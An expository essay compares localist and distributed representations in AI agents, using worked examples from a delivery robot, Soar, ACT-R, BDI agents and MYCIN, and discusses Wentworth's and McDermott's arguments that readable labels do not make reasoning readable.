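# Localist and distributed AI systems: which makes an agent's reasoning easier to read?

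## What localist and distributed representations are

Localist and distributed representation are two ways for a system made of many small parts to hold concepts. In a localist representation, each concept has its own part, such as one node for "child" and another for "car". In a distributed representation, a concept is a pattern across many parts, and each part belongs to the patterns of many concepts. Psychologists and computer scientists have argued over the two since at least the 1980s, mostly as rival accounts of how the brain stores words, faces and objects. Anyone who builds an AI agent, a program that takes in its surroundings and chooses actions, also has to choose between them. The choice affects whether a person can find out afterwards why the agent did what it did.

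### Units, activations and weights

A *unit* is the smallest part of such a system that can be on or off, or more or less active, such as a node in a graph, an entry in a memory or an artificial neuron. Its *activation* is how active it is at a given moment. In the simplest networks, activation is either 1 for on or 0 for off. Units are joined by connections, and each connection has a *weight*, a number for how strongly one unit raises another's activation or, if the number is negative, lowers it. To set a unit's activation, the network multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection and adds up the products. If the total is above a threshold, the unit turns on. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), the chapter from which most later writers take their definitions, uses units of this kind.

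A system's pattern of activation is its interpretation of the present input, while its lasting knowledge lies in the weights, as Plaut and McClelland (2010) point out in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*. So an observer who could read every activation in an agent would know what the agent had detected, but would still need the weights to know why it responded as it did.

A *neuron* is one hidden unit in a trained neural network, meaning a unit that lies between the input and the output. In language models, the neurons are in the feed-forward layers (also called MLP layers), which process each position in the text separately. An *agent architecture* is the fixed design that determines which memories an agent has, how it searches them, and how it chooses an action. One architecture can mix both kinds of representation. For example, an agent might keep a list of plainly labelled memory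 entries and search it with a network whose neurons nobody has labelled.

### Eight concepts, stored twice

A delivery robot that travels along pavements might have eight concepts. Its builder could give each concept its own unit, or could use only three units, for *large*, *human-shaped* and *moves by itself*, and represent each concept as a combination of the three.

| Concept | Eight-unit code | Three-unit code (large, human-shaped, self-moving) |
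|---|---|---|
| stone | 10000000 | 000 |
| cat | 01000000 | 001 |
| doll | 00100000 | 010 |
| child | 00010000 | 011 |
| tree | 00001000 | 100 |
| car | 00000100 | 101 |
| statue | 00000010 | 110 |
| adult | 00000001 | 111 |

With *n* on-off units, a localist code can represent *n* concepts, while a distributed code that uses every combination can represent 2ⁿ. With thirty units, that is thirty concepts versus more than a billion. Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, compares a computer keyboard, where each letter has its own key, with the binary code in which the computer then stores the letter. He adds that most of the extra capacity is wasted when *n* is large, because no brain or machine will ever encounter 2ⁿ different things.

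In the eight-unit code, one active unit identifies the concept, so if the fourth unit is on, the robot has detected a child. In the three-unit code, an active second unit leaves four candidates (doll, child, statue, adult), and the observer has to look at the other two units to decide among them. The three-unit code needs fewer units because each is on for half of the concepts, which is also why one active unit narrows them down very little. Hinton and colleagues give the average information in a unit that is on with probability *p* as −*p* log *p* − (1−*p*) log(1−*p*), which is greatest, at one bit, when the unit is on half the time. If the eight concepts turn up equally often, each unit in the three-unit code reaches that maximum. Each unit in the eight-unit code is on one time in eight and carries about 0.54 bits on average, because most of the time it is off and rules out only one concept.

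A patient observer can still decode the three-unit code by using the table. Ferrone and Zanzotto (2017), in *Symbolic, Distributed and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing*, distinguish two degrees of interpretability. A representation is human-interpretable if each dimension has a specific meaning, and decodable if someone can recover the symbols from the whole representation. The robot's three-unit code is both, because its builder chose three properties that have names. If the builder had assigned the eight patterns at random, the second unit might have been on for stone, car, child and tree, a set that no single word describes. The code would have represented the same number of concepts, but the observer could have read it only with the table.

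### Two concepts at once

Now a child and a car come into view together. In the eight-unit code two units turn on and the observer reads off the pair. In the three-unit code the two patterns land on the same units and add up:

011 + 101 = (1, 1, 2)

But a cat and an adult give

001 + 111 = (1, 1, 2)

and nothing in the three activations separates a child near a car from a man with his cat. Nor is this only the observer's problem. Any later stage of the robot that reads these three units, and nothing else, has to treat the two scenes alike.

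This ambiguity is common. Eight concepts make 28 pairs, and only 12 of those pairs have a sum that no other pair shares. Four pairs share the sum (1, 1, 1). Even this count is generous, because it assumes that units can register a 2 and that the observer knows exactly two concepts are present. With plain on-off units, 13 of the 28 pairs turn on all three units, including the child and the car, and so does an adult alone.

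*Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?* (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2015) describes the *superposition catastrophe* as the impossibility of recovering the original patterns once they have blended, and credits the name to the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg. In *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*, von der Malsburg gives an older example from Frank Rosenblatt. It has four units, which respond to a triangle, a square, anything in the upper half of the visual field and anything in the lower half. A detector for "square on top" fires when the square and upper-half units are on together. A triangle above a square turns on all four units, so the detector fires wrongly.

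Every unit in Rosenblatt's example has a clear label, but labels alone do not record what goes with what. Researchers call this the binding problem. The eight-unit robot would have it if its builder added a unit for *left* and a unit for *right*. With child, car, left and right all on, the active units would not show whether the child or the car is on the left. One remedy is a unit for every combination, such as "child on the left", which doubles the eight units to sixteen. Distinguishing ten distances as well would take 160. As von der Malsburg observes, the number of combinations grows faster than the number of units available to represent them.

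Hinton and colleagues propose that distributed systems use a separate group of units for each role, so that patterns in different roles never share units. In "chimpanzees like onions", the pattern for chimpanzees occupies an "agent" group and the pattern for onions occupies a "patient" group. This requires a copy of the code for each role.

"Superposition" on its own has since acquired another meaning, and the two are easy to confuse. In research on trained networks, a feature is a direction in the network's activity that is taken to stand for one concept. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition as a network holding more features than it has neurons, in directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. This can work well as long as few features are active together. The catastrophe occurs when patterns that overlap too much are active together. An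 older philosophical usage, which LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* attributes to Tim van Gelder, is broader than both and covers any case in which two concepts use the same resources.

### Sparse codes

Most of the interesting cases lie between the robot's two codes. In a *sparse code*, each concept activates several units, but only a small fraction of the total. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, define the sparseness of a code as that fraction, averaged over everything the code can represent.

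If each concept turns on three units out of a hundred, there are 161,700 possible patterns, whereas a localist code of the same size can represent only a hundred concepts. Two patterns picked at random share no unit about 91 percent of the time. When two such patterns are overlaid, six units are on, and these contain twenty different triples, of which two are real and eighteen are what Földiák calls "ghost" items. If every triple stands for some concept, an observer can't tell which two are real. If only a thousand of the 161,700 do, about one overlay in ten contains a ghost that stands for a concept, so the observer can usually identify the pair. This is why Földiák rates local codes as able to show an unlimited number of items at once, sparse codes several, and dense codes (about half the units on) just one.

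Individual units in a sparse code can still be hard to read. Bowers and colleagues distinguish sparseness, which is how many units respond to one thing, from selectivity, which is how many things one unit responds to. In the hundred-unit code with every triple in use, only three units are on for any concept, but each unit responds to 4,851 concepts.

### The 1986 case for distributed codes

Hinton and colleagues begin by calling the localist scheme the most straightforward one, because the structure of the network mirrors the structure of the knowledge in it. They did not dispute that localist codes are easier to understand, but argued that when representations overlap, what a network learns about one thing carries over to similar things, which does not happen with dedicated units.

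Suppose the robot's three units feed a *stop* unit with a threshold of 1.5, all weights start at zero, and the robot is taught once to stop for a child. This lesson adds 1 to the weight from each active unit, here *human-shaped* and *self-moving*. A child now sends a total of 2, so the robot stops. An adult also sends 2, so the robot stops for adults too, though it was never taught about them. A cat, a car, a doll and a statue each send 1, and a tree and a stone send 0, so the robot doesn't stop for any of them. In the eight-unit network, the same lesson changes only the weight from the child unit, so the robot treats adults as it did before.

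In an example from the 1986 chapter, someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. A distributed network makes this generalization automatically because its patterns for the two animals share units. A localist network needs an extra process, such as spreading activation from the chimpanzee unit to the units for similar animals.

Overlap can also do harm, which is called interference. Suppose the robot next learns that it need not stop for adults, because they step aside. The correction subtracts 0.5 from each of the weights from the three active units. The total for an adult drops to 0.5, as intended, but the total for a child drops to 1, and the robot no longer stops for children. One more lesson on a child repairs this by adding 0.5 back to the weights from *human-shaped* and *self-moving*. The total for a child is then 2 again,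 and the total for an adult is 1.5, which is not above the threshold, so the robot behaves correctly. Its knowledge that it should stop for children lies in three weights, −0.5, 1 and 1, and each of them also affects what it does about adults, cars or cats. Hinton and colleagues say of such memories that one cannot point to the place where a particular item is stored.

Their simulation of word reading shows the same effect on a slightly larger scale. A network with 20 intermediate units learned to turn 20 three-letter strings into patterns of meaning, and got 99.9 percent right. Removing one intermediate unit typically raised the error rate slightly for several words rather than deleting a single word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those failures it produced exactly the meaning of another word. This helps a machine that has to survive damage,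 but it makes it harder for an observer to work out what a unit does by removing it and seeing what breaks.

Not all of the 1986 arguments carry over to software agents. One that doesn't is that a localist network must find a spare unit with the right connections for each new concept. If each of a million units is connected at random to ten thousand others, the chance that even one is connected to all six units in a given set is one in a million. This is a serious difficulty for a brain, whose wiring is largely fixed, but a program can create a new memory entry. The argument from generalization still applies, because an agent that keeps "child" and "adult" in separate entries needs some further mechanism before a lesson about one can affect the other.

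The chapter also acknowledges the localist scheme's main attraction, which is that a dedicated unit serves as a "handle" for a name and makes it easier for the theorist to know what the parts of the network stand for. But it warns that if the network's behavior depends on the whole pattern of influences among the units, a builder's sense of understanding the network "can often be illusory".

### Localist relative to what

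"Localist" describes a relation between units and some class of things, not a property that a system either has or lacks. James McClelland and David Rumelhart's 1981 *interactive activation model* of reading illustrates this with three layers of units. Units in the bottom layer respond to strokes at each of four positions in a word, units in the middle layer to letters at each position, and units in the top layer to whole words. The printed word TIME turns on the letter units for T, I, M and E in their places, and these turn on the unit for "time".

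Most researchers call this a localist model because each word has its own unit. But the letter layer by itself fits the definition of a distributed code for words, because each word is a pattern over several letter units and each letter unit takes part in many words. Plaut and McClelland therefore describe that layer as localist relative to letters and distributed relative to words. The robot's three-unit code is likewise localist for *large*, *human-shaped* and *self-moving*, and distributed for children and cars.

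Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, disagrees with this usage and holds that a unit is localist if it has "meaning and interpretation" on its own, whatever larger patterns it joins. On his account, all three layers of the reading model are localist because all their units have labels. The two sides agree about how the model works but disagree about what "localist" means. Someone trying to read an agent first wants to know whether a single unit means anything by itself, which is Roy's criterion. Under the relative definition, what the unit's meaning is about must also be specified. Page (2000), in *Connectionist modelling in psychology*, a defence of localist models, leaves room for both definitions, since it defines such models by the presence of localist representations and not by the absence of distributed ones.

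Activations alone may not show which kind of code a system uses. In the reading model, the input BLUR strongly activates its own word unit and partly activates the unit for "blue". Several units are therefore active for one word, and one unit is active for several words, as in a distributed code. The weights are better evidence. Plaut and McClelland note that removing the single unit for "time" stops the model from recognizing TIME as a word.

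They also raise a harder problem, which is deciding what should get a unit. They use toast as an example. Nobody has a unit for the particular slice they ate this morning, so the unit must stand for a class. But toast differs in its bread, its slicing and what is spread on it, and each difference matters on some occasion. Wherever the builder stops adding units, some distinction that matters will go without one. The robot's child unit, for example, covers both a toddler and a fourteen-year-old. If the robot ought to treat them differently, its eight units can't represent the distinction.

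### Three tests of readability

An observer therefore needs a unit's label and more to know why an agent acted. Three separate tests help in assessing any design, and the eight-unit robot can serve as an example for each.

A representation is localist if each unit has a meaning on its own. For example, when a robot's fourth unit is on, an observer can say "it has detected a child" without looking at any other unit.

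The *path* test is whether the observer can tell how that part led to the action. The robot stopped because the child unit pushed the stop unit over its threshold. The observer can check this by switching off the child unit and seeing whether the robot still stops.

*Completeness* means that the account leaves out nothing that mattered. If a low battery was also raising the stop unit's activation through an unlabelled connection, then "it stopped because of the child" is true but leaves out a cause.

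## The case for agents with one unit per concept

The eight-unit robot passes the meaning test because its builder decided what each unit would stand for before switching it on. Supporters of localist agents want to keep that property in systems large enough to do useful work. They argue that if every belief, goal and rule has its own labelled entry, an observer can look up why the agent acted instead of reverse-engineering it. Programmers have built agents this way since at least the early 1980s, and three of their designs are still in use: Soar, ACT-R and the belief-desire-intention agent. But the best-known argument for one unit per concept comes from psychology.

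### Page's localist manifesto

In a 2000 paper subtitled "a localist manifesto", Page defended models with one unit per concept. Psychologists who modelled the mind with neural networks had spent the previous decade mostly on fully distributed models, and he thought they had underestimated localist ones. He proposed a general localist model, argued that it had many of the properties people valued in distributed networks, and concluded that psychologists should prefer it.

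Page asked for less than the word "manifesto" suggests. *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices, and complementary-learning systems* (Page, 2017) restates his definition, by which a model of word reading is localist if every familiar word has at least one unit that reaches its maximum activation when that word appears. The rest of the model can be distributed to any degree. A word can also have several units of its own, so that the model can lose one and still represent the word. Page was arguing against "thoroughgoing distributed representation", the view that a model neither needs nor should have any such units.

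On this definition, a unit can respond partly to things it does not stand for, as the unit for "blue" does to BLUR in the 1981 reading model. Page imagines a unit for his great-aunt that responds strongly to a picture of his grandmother, who looked like her, and barely at all to one of the wrestler Giant Haystacks. The unit helps to tell the grandmother from the wrestler while standing for neither. Similarly, the robot's child unit might be half active because the robot is looking at a doll. Page used this point against a 1996 study by Abbott, Rolls and Tovee, who recorded from 14 face-responsive cells in monkeys. They found that the number of faces they could tell apart from the recordings grew exponentially with the number of cells, and took this as proof of a distributed code. Page simulated a network he knew to be localist and got the same pattern, so the recordings could not show which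 code the cells used.

Most of the advantages Page listed were computational. Cook replied in *Localist representations and theoretical clarity* (2000) that the most important difference was clarity. He wrote that distributed representations are "normally closed to theoretical interpretation", while the workings of a localist network can have a transparent meaning. Martindale (2000) also found distributed models difficult to understand. His example was the missing fundamental, a pitch that listeners hear although its frequency is absent from the sound. He thought a localist model could explain it easily and a distributed one only with great difficulty. In his response to commentators, *Sticking to the manifesto* (2000), Page added that localist models provide a foundation for symbolic models, which work on explicit, named items.

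The main reply came from Plaut and McClelland (2000), in *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations*. They argued that learning should discover whatever representation solves the task, rather than modellers deciding in advance what the units stand for. They also saw no obvious advantage to an animal in having units that are convenient for a modeller to label. This is a serious objection to a theory of the brain, but a much weaker one to a proposal for building agents, because engineers can choose a design for its readability.

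Plaut and McClelland's point about generalization does apply to agents. Page had said that localist units can respond to similar things in similar ways. Plaut and McClelland answered that this similarity comes entirely from the distributed patterns that feed the localist units, and that Page had not explained how a network would find those patterns. *The case against distributed representations* (2000) likewise argues that generalization always involves distributed representations. Carpenter (1999), in *Combining distributed and localist computations in real-time neural networks*, adds that a network with one winning unit at the top must still solve the problems of distributed codes in its lower layers. Page can accept all of this, but it means that the readable units may depend on a layer that nobody can read, which becomes a practical problem once a robot gets its input from a camera.

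Researchers have also built trainable neural networks that are localist. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2024) describes a logical neural network in which each neuron corresponds to one logical statement, so each connection has a meaning too. Most localist agents, though, are symbolic programs, whose units are memory entries and rules.

### How a Soar agent chooses

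Soar is an agent architecture that its developers have been extending since the early 1980s. Its working memory holds the agent's current situation and goals as triples of an object, an attribute and a value, such as "gripper, holding, nothing". Its knowledge of how to act is stored as if-then rules. Laird (2022) explains in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* that Soar chooses between *operators*, which are possible actions, and that each rule contributes one piece of knowledge to that choice. A simple rule-based system instead picks one matching rule and carries it out.

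In Laird's example, a robot arm has to build a tower of blocks in a particular place. A proposal rule suggests unstacking any block that sits on another and has nothing on top of it. Suppose blocks A, B and C all qualify, so the rule fires three times and creates three operators. An evaluation rule rejects moving A because A is already part of the tower. Another rule, added here for illustration, prefers B to C because B goes next in the tower. Once no more rules can fire, a fixed decision procedure compares these preferences and selects the operator for B. An application rule then sends the command to the motor.

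To find out why the arm moved B, an observer reads which rules fired and which entries matched their conditions. Soar has a trace command that prints rules as they fire and retract. The observer can also test this explanation by deleting a rule and running the agent again. Without the rule that rejects A, nothing would rank A against B, and Soar would reach what Laird calls an *impasse*.

An impasse arises when the agent has no operator to consider, can't choose between several, or has chosen one but doesn't know how to carry it out. Soar then opens a *substate*, a separate workspace in which the agent selects further operators to solve the problem. The substate includes a description of what went wrong, so an observer can see from the record where the agent's knowledge ran out.

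Soar's *explain* command shows how detailed the record can be. In the manual's example, a gripper has to move above a block before picking it up. Rule firing number 30 proposed the move. The trace lists its nine conditions, including that the gripper was up, was holding nothing and was not already above that block. It also shows where each condition came from. Three earlier rule firings created four of them, and the other five came from the larger problem the agent was working on. An observer can look up each of those earlier firings.

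The example also involves learning, which makes the record harder to follow. When Soar solves a problem in a substate, it can store the solution as a new rule and skip the intermediate steps next time. The rule in the gripper example has 14 conditions and summarizes five firings. In some real-world agents, according to Soar's manual, a single learned rule replaces hundreds. The rule's conditions still have labels, but the agent no longer goes through the reasoning that justified it, so an observer can't read that reasoning when the rule fires. Soar has an explain command because, according to its documentation, the way it forms these rules is far more difficult to understand. But someone has to request the recording, and if an agent learned its rules without it, an observer would find the rules without their history.

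### Recalling a memory in ACT-R

The designers of ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought, Rational) built it mainly to model human thinking. A memory entry in ACT-R is a *chunk*, a named item with labelled slots, and a rule is a *production*. (In Soar, "chunk" means a learned rule.) According to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022), one production fires at a time and can retrieve a chunk using a partial description. If several chunks match, ACT-R retrieves the one with the highest activation.

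Activation has a part that depends on past use and a part that depends on the present context:

A = B + Σ W·S

B = ln(Σ t^−0.5)

Here *t* is the number of seconds since each past use of the memory, so recent and frequent use both raise B. Each item in the agent's current goal has a weight W, and S is the strength of that item's association with the memory.

Suppose the delivery robot needs to know about the north gate of a park. Memory 1 is that the gate is open, and the robot used that memory 4 and 100 seconds ago. Memory 2 is that the gate closes on Sundays, and the robot used that memory 25 seconds ago. Today is Sunday, and the robot's current goal contains "Sunday", which adds 1.5 to memory 2 and nothing to memory 1.

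| | Past use, B | Context, Σ W·S | Activation, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory 1: gate is open | ln(0.5 + 0.1) = −0.51 | 0 | −0.51 |
| Memory 2: gate closes on Sundays | ln(0.2) = −1.61 | 1.5 | −0.11 |

Memory 2 has the higher activation, so the agent retrieves it, and a production sends the robot to the south gate. Retrieval also requires activation above a threshold. *Run ACT-R Simulation* gives the default threshold as 0, which is too high for either memory to be retrieved. The example therefore needs a lower threshold, such as the −2 in *Activation of Chunks and Base-Level Learning* (2020), a set of notes on the ACT-R tutorial.

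An observer can read every term in this calculation. The robot recalled the Sunday closing because "Sunday" was in its goal, and without that item it would have recalled memory 1. The observer can also calculate how much context was needed. Before the logarithm, the two memories' past use comes to 0.6 and 0.2, a ratio of three, so any boost above ln 3, or about 1.10, is enough to change which one the robot recalls. It's hard to imagine getting an account like this from an ordinary trained network in a few minutes.

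But the names alone don't explain the choice. Suppose "Sunday" had added only 1.0. Memory 2 would then have lost, with −0.61 against −0.51 for memory 1. If the robot had waited a minute without using either memory, B would have fallen to −1.59 for memory 1 and −2.22 for memory 2, and memory 2 would have won with the same boost of 1.0. The robot would have gone to a different gate even though its memories, goal and rules were the same. "It remembered that the gate closes on Sundays" would be true, but it would leave out why the robot remembered that instead of the other memory.

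Many ACT-R models also add random noise to each activation, which adds to the difficulty. With independent noise at the tutorial's setting of 0.5, memory 2 would be retrieved in the original example only about 63% of the time. A complete trace therefore has to include the random numbers.

A programmer can see these figures by turning on an ACT-R setting that prints the activation calculation, but the agent itself has no direct access to them. Laird describes a "wall" between an agent's data and the numbers the architecture keeps about that data, such as activation and the *utility* score that helps to select a production. No production can test those numbers directly. If the robot had to explain itself from its working memory, it could report what it recalled but could only guess why. ACT-R also has a second kind of retrieval that blends the values in all the matching memories, giving more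 weight to the more active ones. If one memory puts the gate 100 metres away and another puts it at 200, the robot may act on a distance that appears in neither.

### Following an action back to its reasons

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent has separate entries for its beliefs, its long-term goals (desires) and the goals it is currently pursuing (intentions), and it chooses among plans that a programmer wrote. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research in the social sciences, reports that people explain deliberate actions by beliefs, desires and intentions, and think an explanation makes no sense when the three are inconsistent. Someone who isn't a programmer can therefore follow a BDI agent's record with little translation.

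*The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) provides a formal vocabulary for recording an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. A belief can motivate a desire and support an intention, and an intention can fulfil a desire. If an agent sets off for a shop, a reader can follow these links back to its desire to buy groceries and its belief that the shop is open.

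An explanation is often more useful when it goes back further than the immediate cause. In an example from *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (2022), a drone visited a location because it flew there, which is true but unhelpful. Tracing the cause of the drone's intention leads to another agent's request. But this method relies on a separate module to recognize the intention, and the paper treats that module as a black box. If an agent stores its own intentions, no module has to infer them.

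Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, shows how software can turn the record into an answer. His example agent wants coffee. It can use the office kitchen, which requires a staff card, or a machine in Ann's office, which requires Ann to be there, or a shop, which requires money. The agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. Asked why it fetched its own card, the software searches the tree of goals and plans above that action and collects six factors:

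- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

When people ask why an agent did something, they usually have a particular alternative in mind. If they ask why the agent took its own card *instead of* a colleague's, the software gives a contrastive explanation, which leaves out the factors the two options share. It says only that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. Winikoff ran the method on 1,000 randomly generated goal trees. The typical contrastive explanation stopped growing once the full explanation exceeded about ten factors.

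The preferences are the weak part of these answers. In the basic method, if the agent didn't take an available option, the software reports that the agent valued it less, which is close to restating the choice. Winikoff notes that a programmer can get a more informative answer by adding the effects of each option on the agent's values, such as cost and quality.

He also tested the explanations on people. The analysis covered 104 participants, who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone and received full explanations, contrastive ones or none. Neither kind of explanation produced more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people given full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people given none. Contrastive explanations did produce more trust than full ones, and Winikoff suspects that the full ones were too long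 or too complex. These results are a reason to be cautious about showing users the whole trace. But the survey measured trust, confidence and how well people felt they understood, not whether they could predict what the agent would do next. Someone who became less confident after reading an accurate trace may still have understood it.

In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) apply the same approach to robots in places such as nuclear plants, though they had not yet built their design. A BDI agent makes the high-level decisions, and a separate component called the Explainer records which plan the agent chose and what triggered it. All of the robot's information passes through these two components. Other components may also communicate directly, provided that the agent and the Explainer receive the same information.

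Their example is a rover that patrols a store of radioactive waste. On its way from waypoint A to waypoint B, it detects an obstacle and goes to waypoint C instead. When the operator asks why, the Explainer can cite the sensor reading, the belief that something was in the way and the rule against collisions. An inspector could also ask why the rover can't go to a waypoint that is too close to a drum. The Explainer would then have the agent try out the instruction without moving, and report the condition that blocked it. This lets the inspector look for unsafe choices before the rover makes them.

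Another benefit, according to Luckcuck and colleagues, is that software can check some BDI programs exhaustively. A trace covers one decision, whereas a *program model checker* can establish that a property holds across all of the program's possible runs. One of their sample properties is that a rover agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. That would be a strong guarantee about the agent's reasoning, but the agent could still be wrong about where the rover is.

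### Rules without their reasons

Researchers at Stanford developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections, using several hundred if-then rules. When the program prompted for information, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was evaluating. Typing HOW showed the rules behind a conclusion.

William Clancey, who had tried to use MYCIN for teaching, explained in 1983 why this was not enough. One of his examples is a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, because the drug binds to growing teeth and bones and can permanently discolour the teeth. MYCIN could show the rule but had no record of the reason, so a student who asked why would only get the rule back. The reason matters to anyone deciding whether to make an exception, for example when a child's life is at risk.

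Clancey also found conditions whose purpose was not clear from the rules themselves. One rule about meningitis checks that the patient is an adult before checking for alcoholism. The age condition is mainly there to stop the program from asking whether a small child is an alcoholic, but it looks like more medical evidence.

One reply is to store the reasons too. Clancey later worked on a successor, NEOMYCIN, which kept the strategy for making a diagnosis separate from the medical facts so that the program could explain both. Every chain of justifications ends in something nobody wrote down, but a few layers may be all a doctor needs.

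The chemistry of tetracycline played no part in MYCIN's computation, although the rule's author knew it. The trace is therefore complete as an account of what made MYCIN advise against the drug: it shows the rule that produced the advice. It does not show whether the rule is a good one, but a doctor who sees the rule can at least raise that question. Clancey's criticism is harder to answer when no person wrote the rule. When an ACT-R agent has learned a utility score from rewards, there is no author to consult. *NL2GenSym* (2025) describes a system in which language models write rules for Soar, and an observer may have no way to find the reasons behind those rules.

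### Symbols from a neural network

Doctors supplied MYCIN's facts, but a robot has to get its own, and most robots now get them from neural networks. Standard ACT-R assumes that something else has already turned sights and sounds into symbols. In *Enabling High-Level Machine Reasoning with Cognitive Neuro-Symbolic Systems*, Oltramari (2023) proposes a neural module that does this and feeds ACT-R's perception. His example of a production, for a program that helps mechanics, is that if an engine holds compression well and the fuel system works, the next thing to check is the spark plugs. If a technician supplies those two facts, someone reading the trace can ask her how she knows them, but if a neural network supplies them, the trace ends at the network's output.

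Luckcuck and colleagues accept neural networks in their rover but restrict them to narrow jobs such as classifying images. If the obstacle on the way to waypoint B were only a shadow, the trace would show correct reasoning from a false belief. It would not explain why the network mistook the shadow for an object, so the explanation would fail the completeness test.

Their design partly remedies this by storing the raw sensor data next to each belief, so the operator can look at the picture and see the shadow. She still won't know what misled the network, but she will know which part of the rover to fix. A false belief means the fault is in perception, and engineers can test the vision network separately on thousands of images. If the belief was true and the rover still did the wrong thing, the fault is in the plans, which the engineers can read.

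This is a real advantage over an agent that is one large network from camera to wheels, but it shrinks as more of the decision is settled in perception. The rover has a mission, a map, several waypoints and a set of safety rules, so plenty of reasoning remains after it detects an obstacle. The delivery robot at the kerb has much less left to decide. Once a network has classified the small figure ahead as a child or a doll, a single rule determines what the robot does, and the trace covers only that rule.

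Some newer designs use a neural network for advice as well as for perception. *CogRec* (2025) describes a Soar agent that makes recommendations and consults a language model whenever it reaches an impasse. Soar then turns the model's solution into a permanent rule. After that, the trace shows the rule firing by name, but not why the language model gave that advice. The rule is at least explicit, so a person can read it, test it on other cases and delete it if it is wrong.

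## The objection that readable labels are not readable reasoning

An observer can follow a Soar trace largely because the rules and memory entries have English names. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that models built from logic or probability are no easier to interpret than neural networks, and only look easier because someone has labelled their parts with familiar words. If he is right, giving each concept its own labelled unit makes an agent look readable without making its reasoning any easier to read.

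### Sprinkler, rain and random strings

Wentworth's example is a causal model in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with five nodes and arrows from causes to effects. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs. Rain or the sprinkler can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery.

He gives no numbers, so suppose that on a summer day the sprinkler runs with probability 0.4 and rain falls with probability 0.1, independently, and that the pavement gets wet whenever at least one of them happens. The model computes the probability of a wet pavement as 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.46. If someone finds the pavement wet, the probability that the sprinkler ran rises from 0.4 to 0.4/0.46, or about 0.87. If they then learn that it rained, the probability falls back to 0.4, because rain alone would have wet the pavement.

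Wentworth then replaces every name with a random string and points out that the same model could describe something else, such as how well a person sleeps.

| Pavement model | Random strings | Sleep model |
|---|---|---|
| season | G0417 | season |
| sprinkler | G2290 | room temperature |
| rain | G1835 | exercise |
| wet pavement | G3306 | sleep quality |
| slipperiness | G0952 | productivity the next day |

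The arithmetic is the same in all three columns. When G3306 turns on, the probability of G2290 rises from 0.4 to 0.87, and when G1835 also turns on, it falls back to 0.4. In the sleep version, there is an 87 percent chance after a bad night that the room was too hot, which drops to 40 percent once we learn that the person also skipped their exercise. Nothing in the model makes the garden labels more correct than the sleep labels.

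A causal model isn't supposed to connect its own labels to the world, so this objection might seem unfair. Wentworth agrees about causal models, but thinks interpretability is about making exactly that connection. Researchers studying a trained network count it as a success when they find a neuron that reliably responds to trees. The equivalent task for a causal model would be to cross out the labels and work out what each node represents, and he sees no reason to expect this to be any easier. A node called "tree" might not track trees very well, and its name doesn't help anyone check whether it does.

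The delivery robot's eight units are open to the same objection. If its builder renames the child unit "G4" or "doll", the robot still stops for children, because the weight from that unit to the stop unit hasn't changed. An observer reading the trace won't know what "G4" means, but "doll" will lead her to believe that the robot stops for toys. Wentworth is worried enough about such false beliefs to suggest that we may be lucky that neural networks have overtaken the alternatives, since nobody who looks at a mass of unlabelled units imagines that they already understand it.

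### McDermott's renaming test

Wentworth calls the names in his example "suggestively-named LISP tokens", after LISP, for decades the standard programming language in AI. The complaint dates back at least to McDermott's *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), which made fun of several bad habits among AI researchers. McDermott admitted to having them himself, as Ireson-Paine notes in a summary of the paper.

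One of his targets was the semantic network, a diagram of concepts joined by labelled links. *Truly Part of You* retells his example, in which a node called HAPPINESS has an IS-A link to a node called STATE-OF-MIND. A reader thinks of everything she knows about happiness, but the program contains only two tokens and a link. McDermott suggested replacing key names with *gensyms*, meaningless names that LISP generates automatically, to see whether the programmer still admires the system. Replacing STATE-OF-MIND gives IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which he thought looked "much more dubious". If all three names were replaced, the program would record only that one unknown thing has some unknown relation to another.

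McDermott was just as suspicious of the names that programmers gave to procedures. *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes his remark that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". McDermott suggested that the researcher call it G0034 instead and see if he could convince anyone that G0034 does some part of understanding. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has since used McDermott's phrase "wishful mnemonics" to name a common fallacy about AI.

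McDermott and Wentworth use the same exercise to make different points. McDermott wanted to know whether a program could do what its names implied. A program can pass his test if it has enough internal structure for the renamed part to still behave as the concept should. Wentworth wants to know whether a reader can work out what the part stands for, which may be hard even when the program works perfectly.

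In a belief-desire-intention agent, the labels that describe the agent's architecture are much easier to check than those that describe its surroundings. A programmer can show from the code alone that an entry deserves the name "intention", by pointing to the part that keeps the agent working towards it until it succeeds or has to give up. But she can't show by reading the code that an entry called "obstacle ahead" turns on when, and only when, there is an obstacle ahead.

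### Who wrote the label

Wentworth's exercise removes every label, however it got there. In a hand-built memory, the label records what the designer intended a unit to stand for, and she writes the program so that the unit turns on at the right times. In a learned memory, training sets the weights and leaves the units unnamed, so anyone who wants a label has to study the units and supply one.

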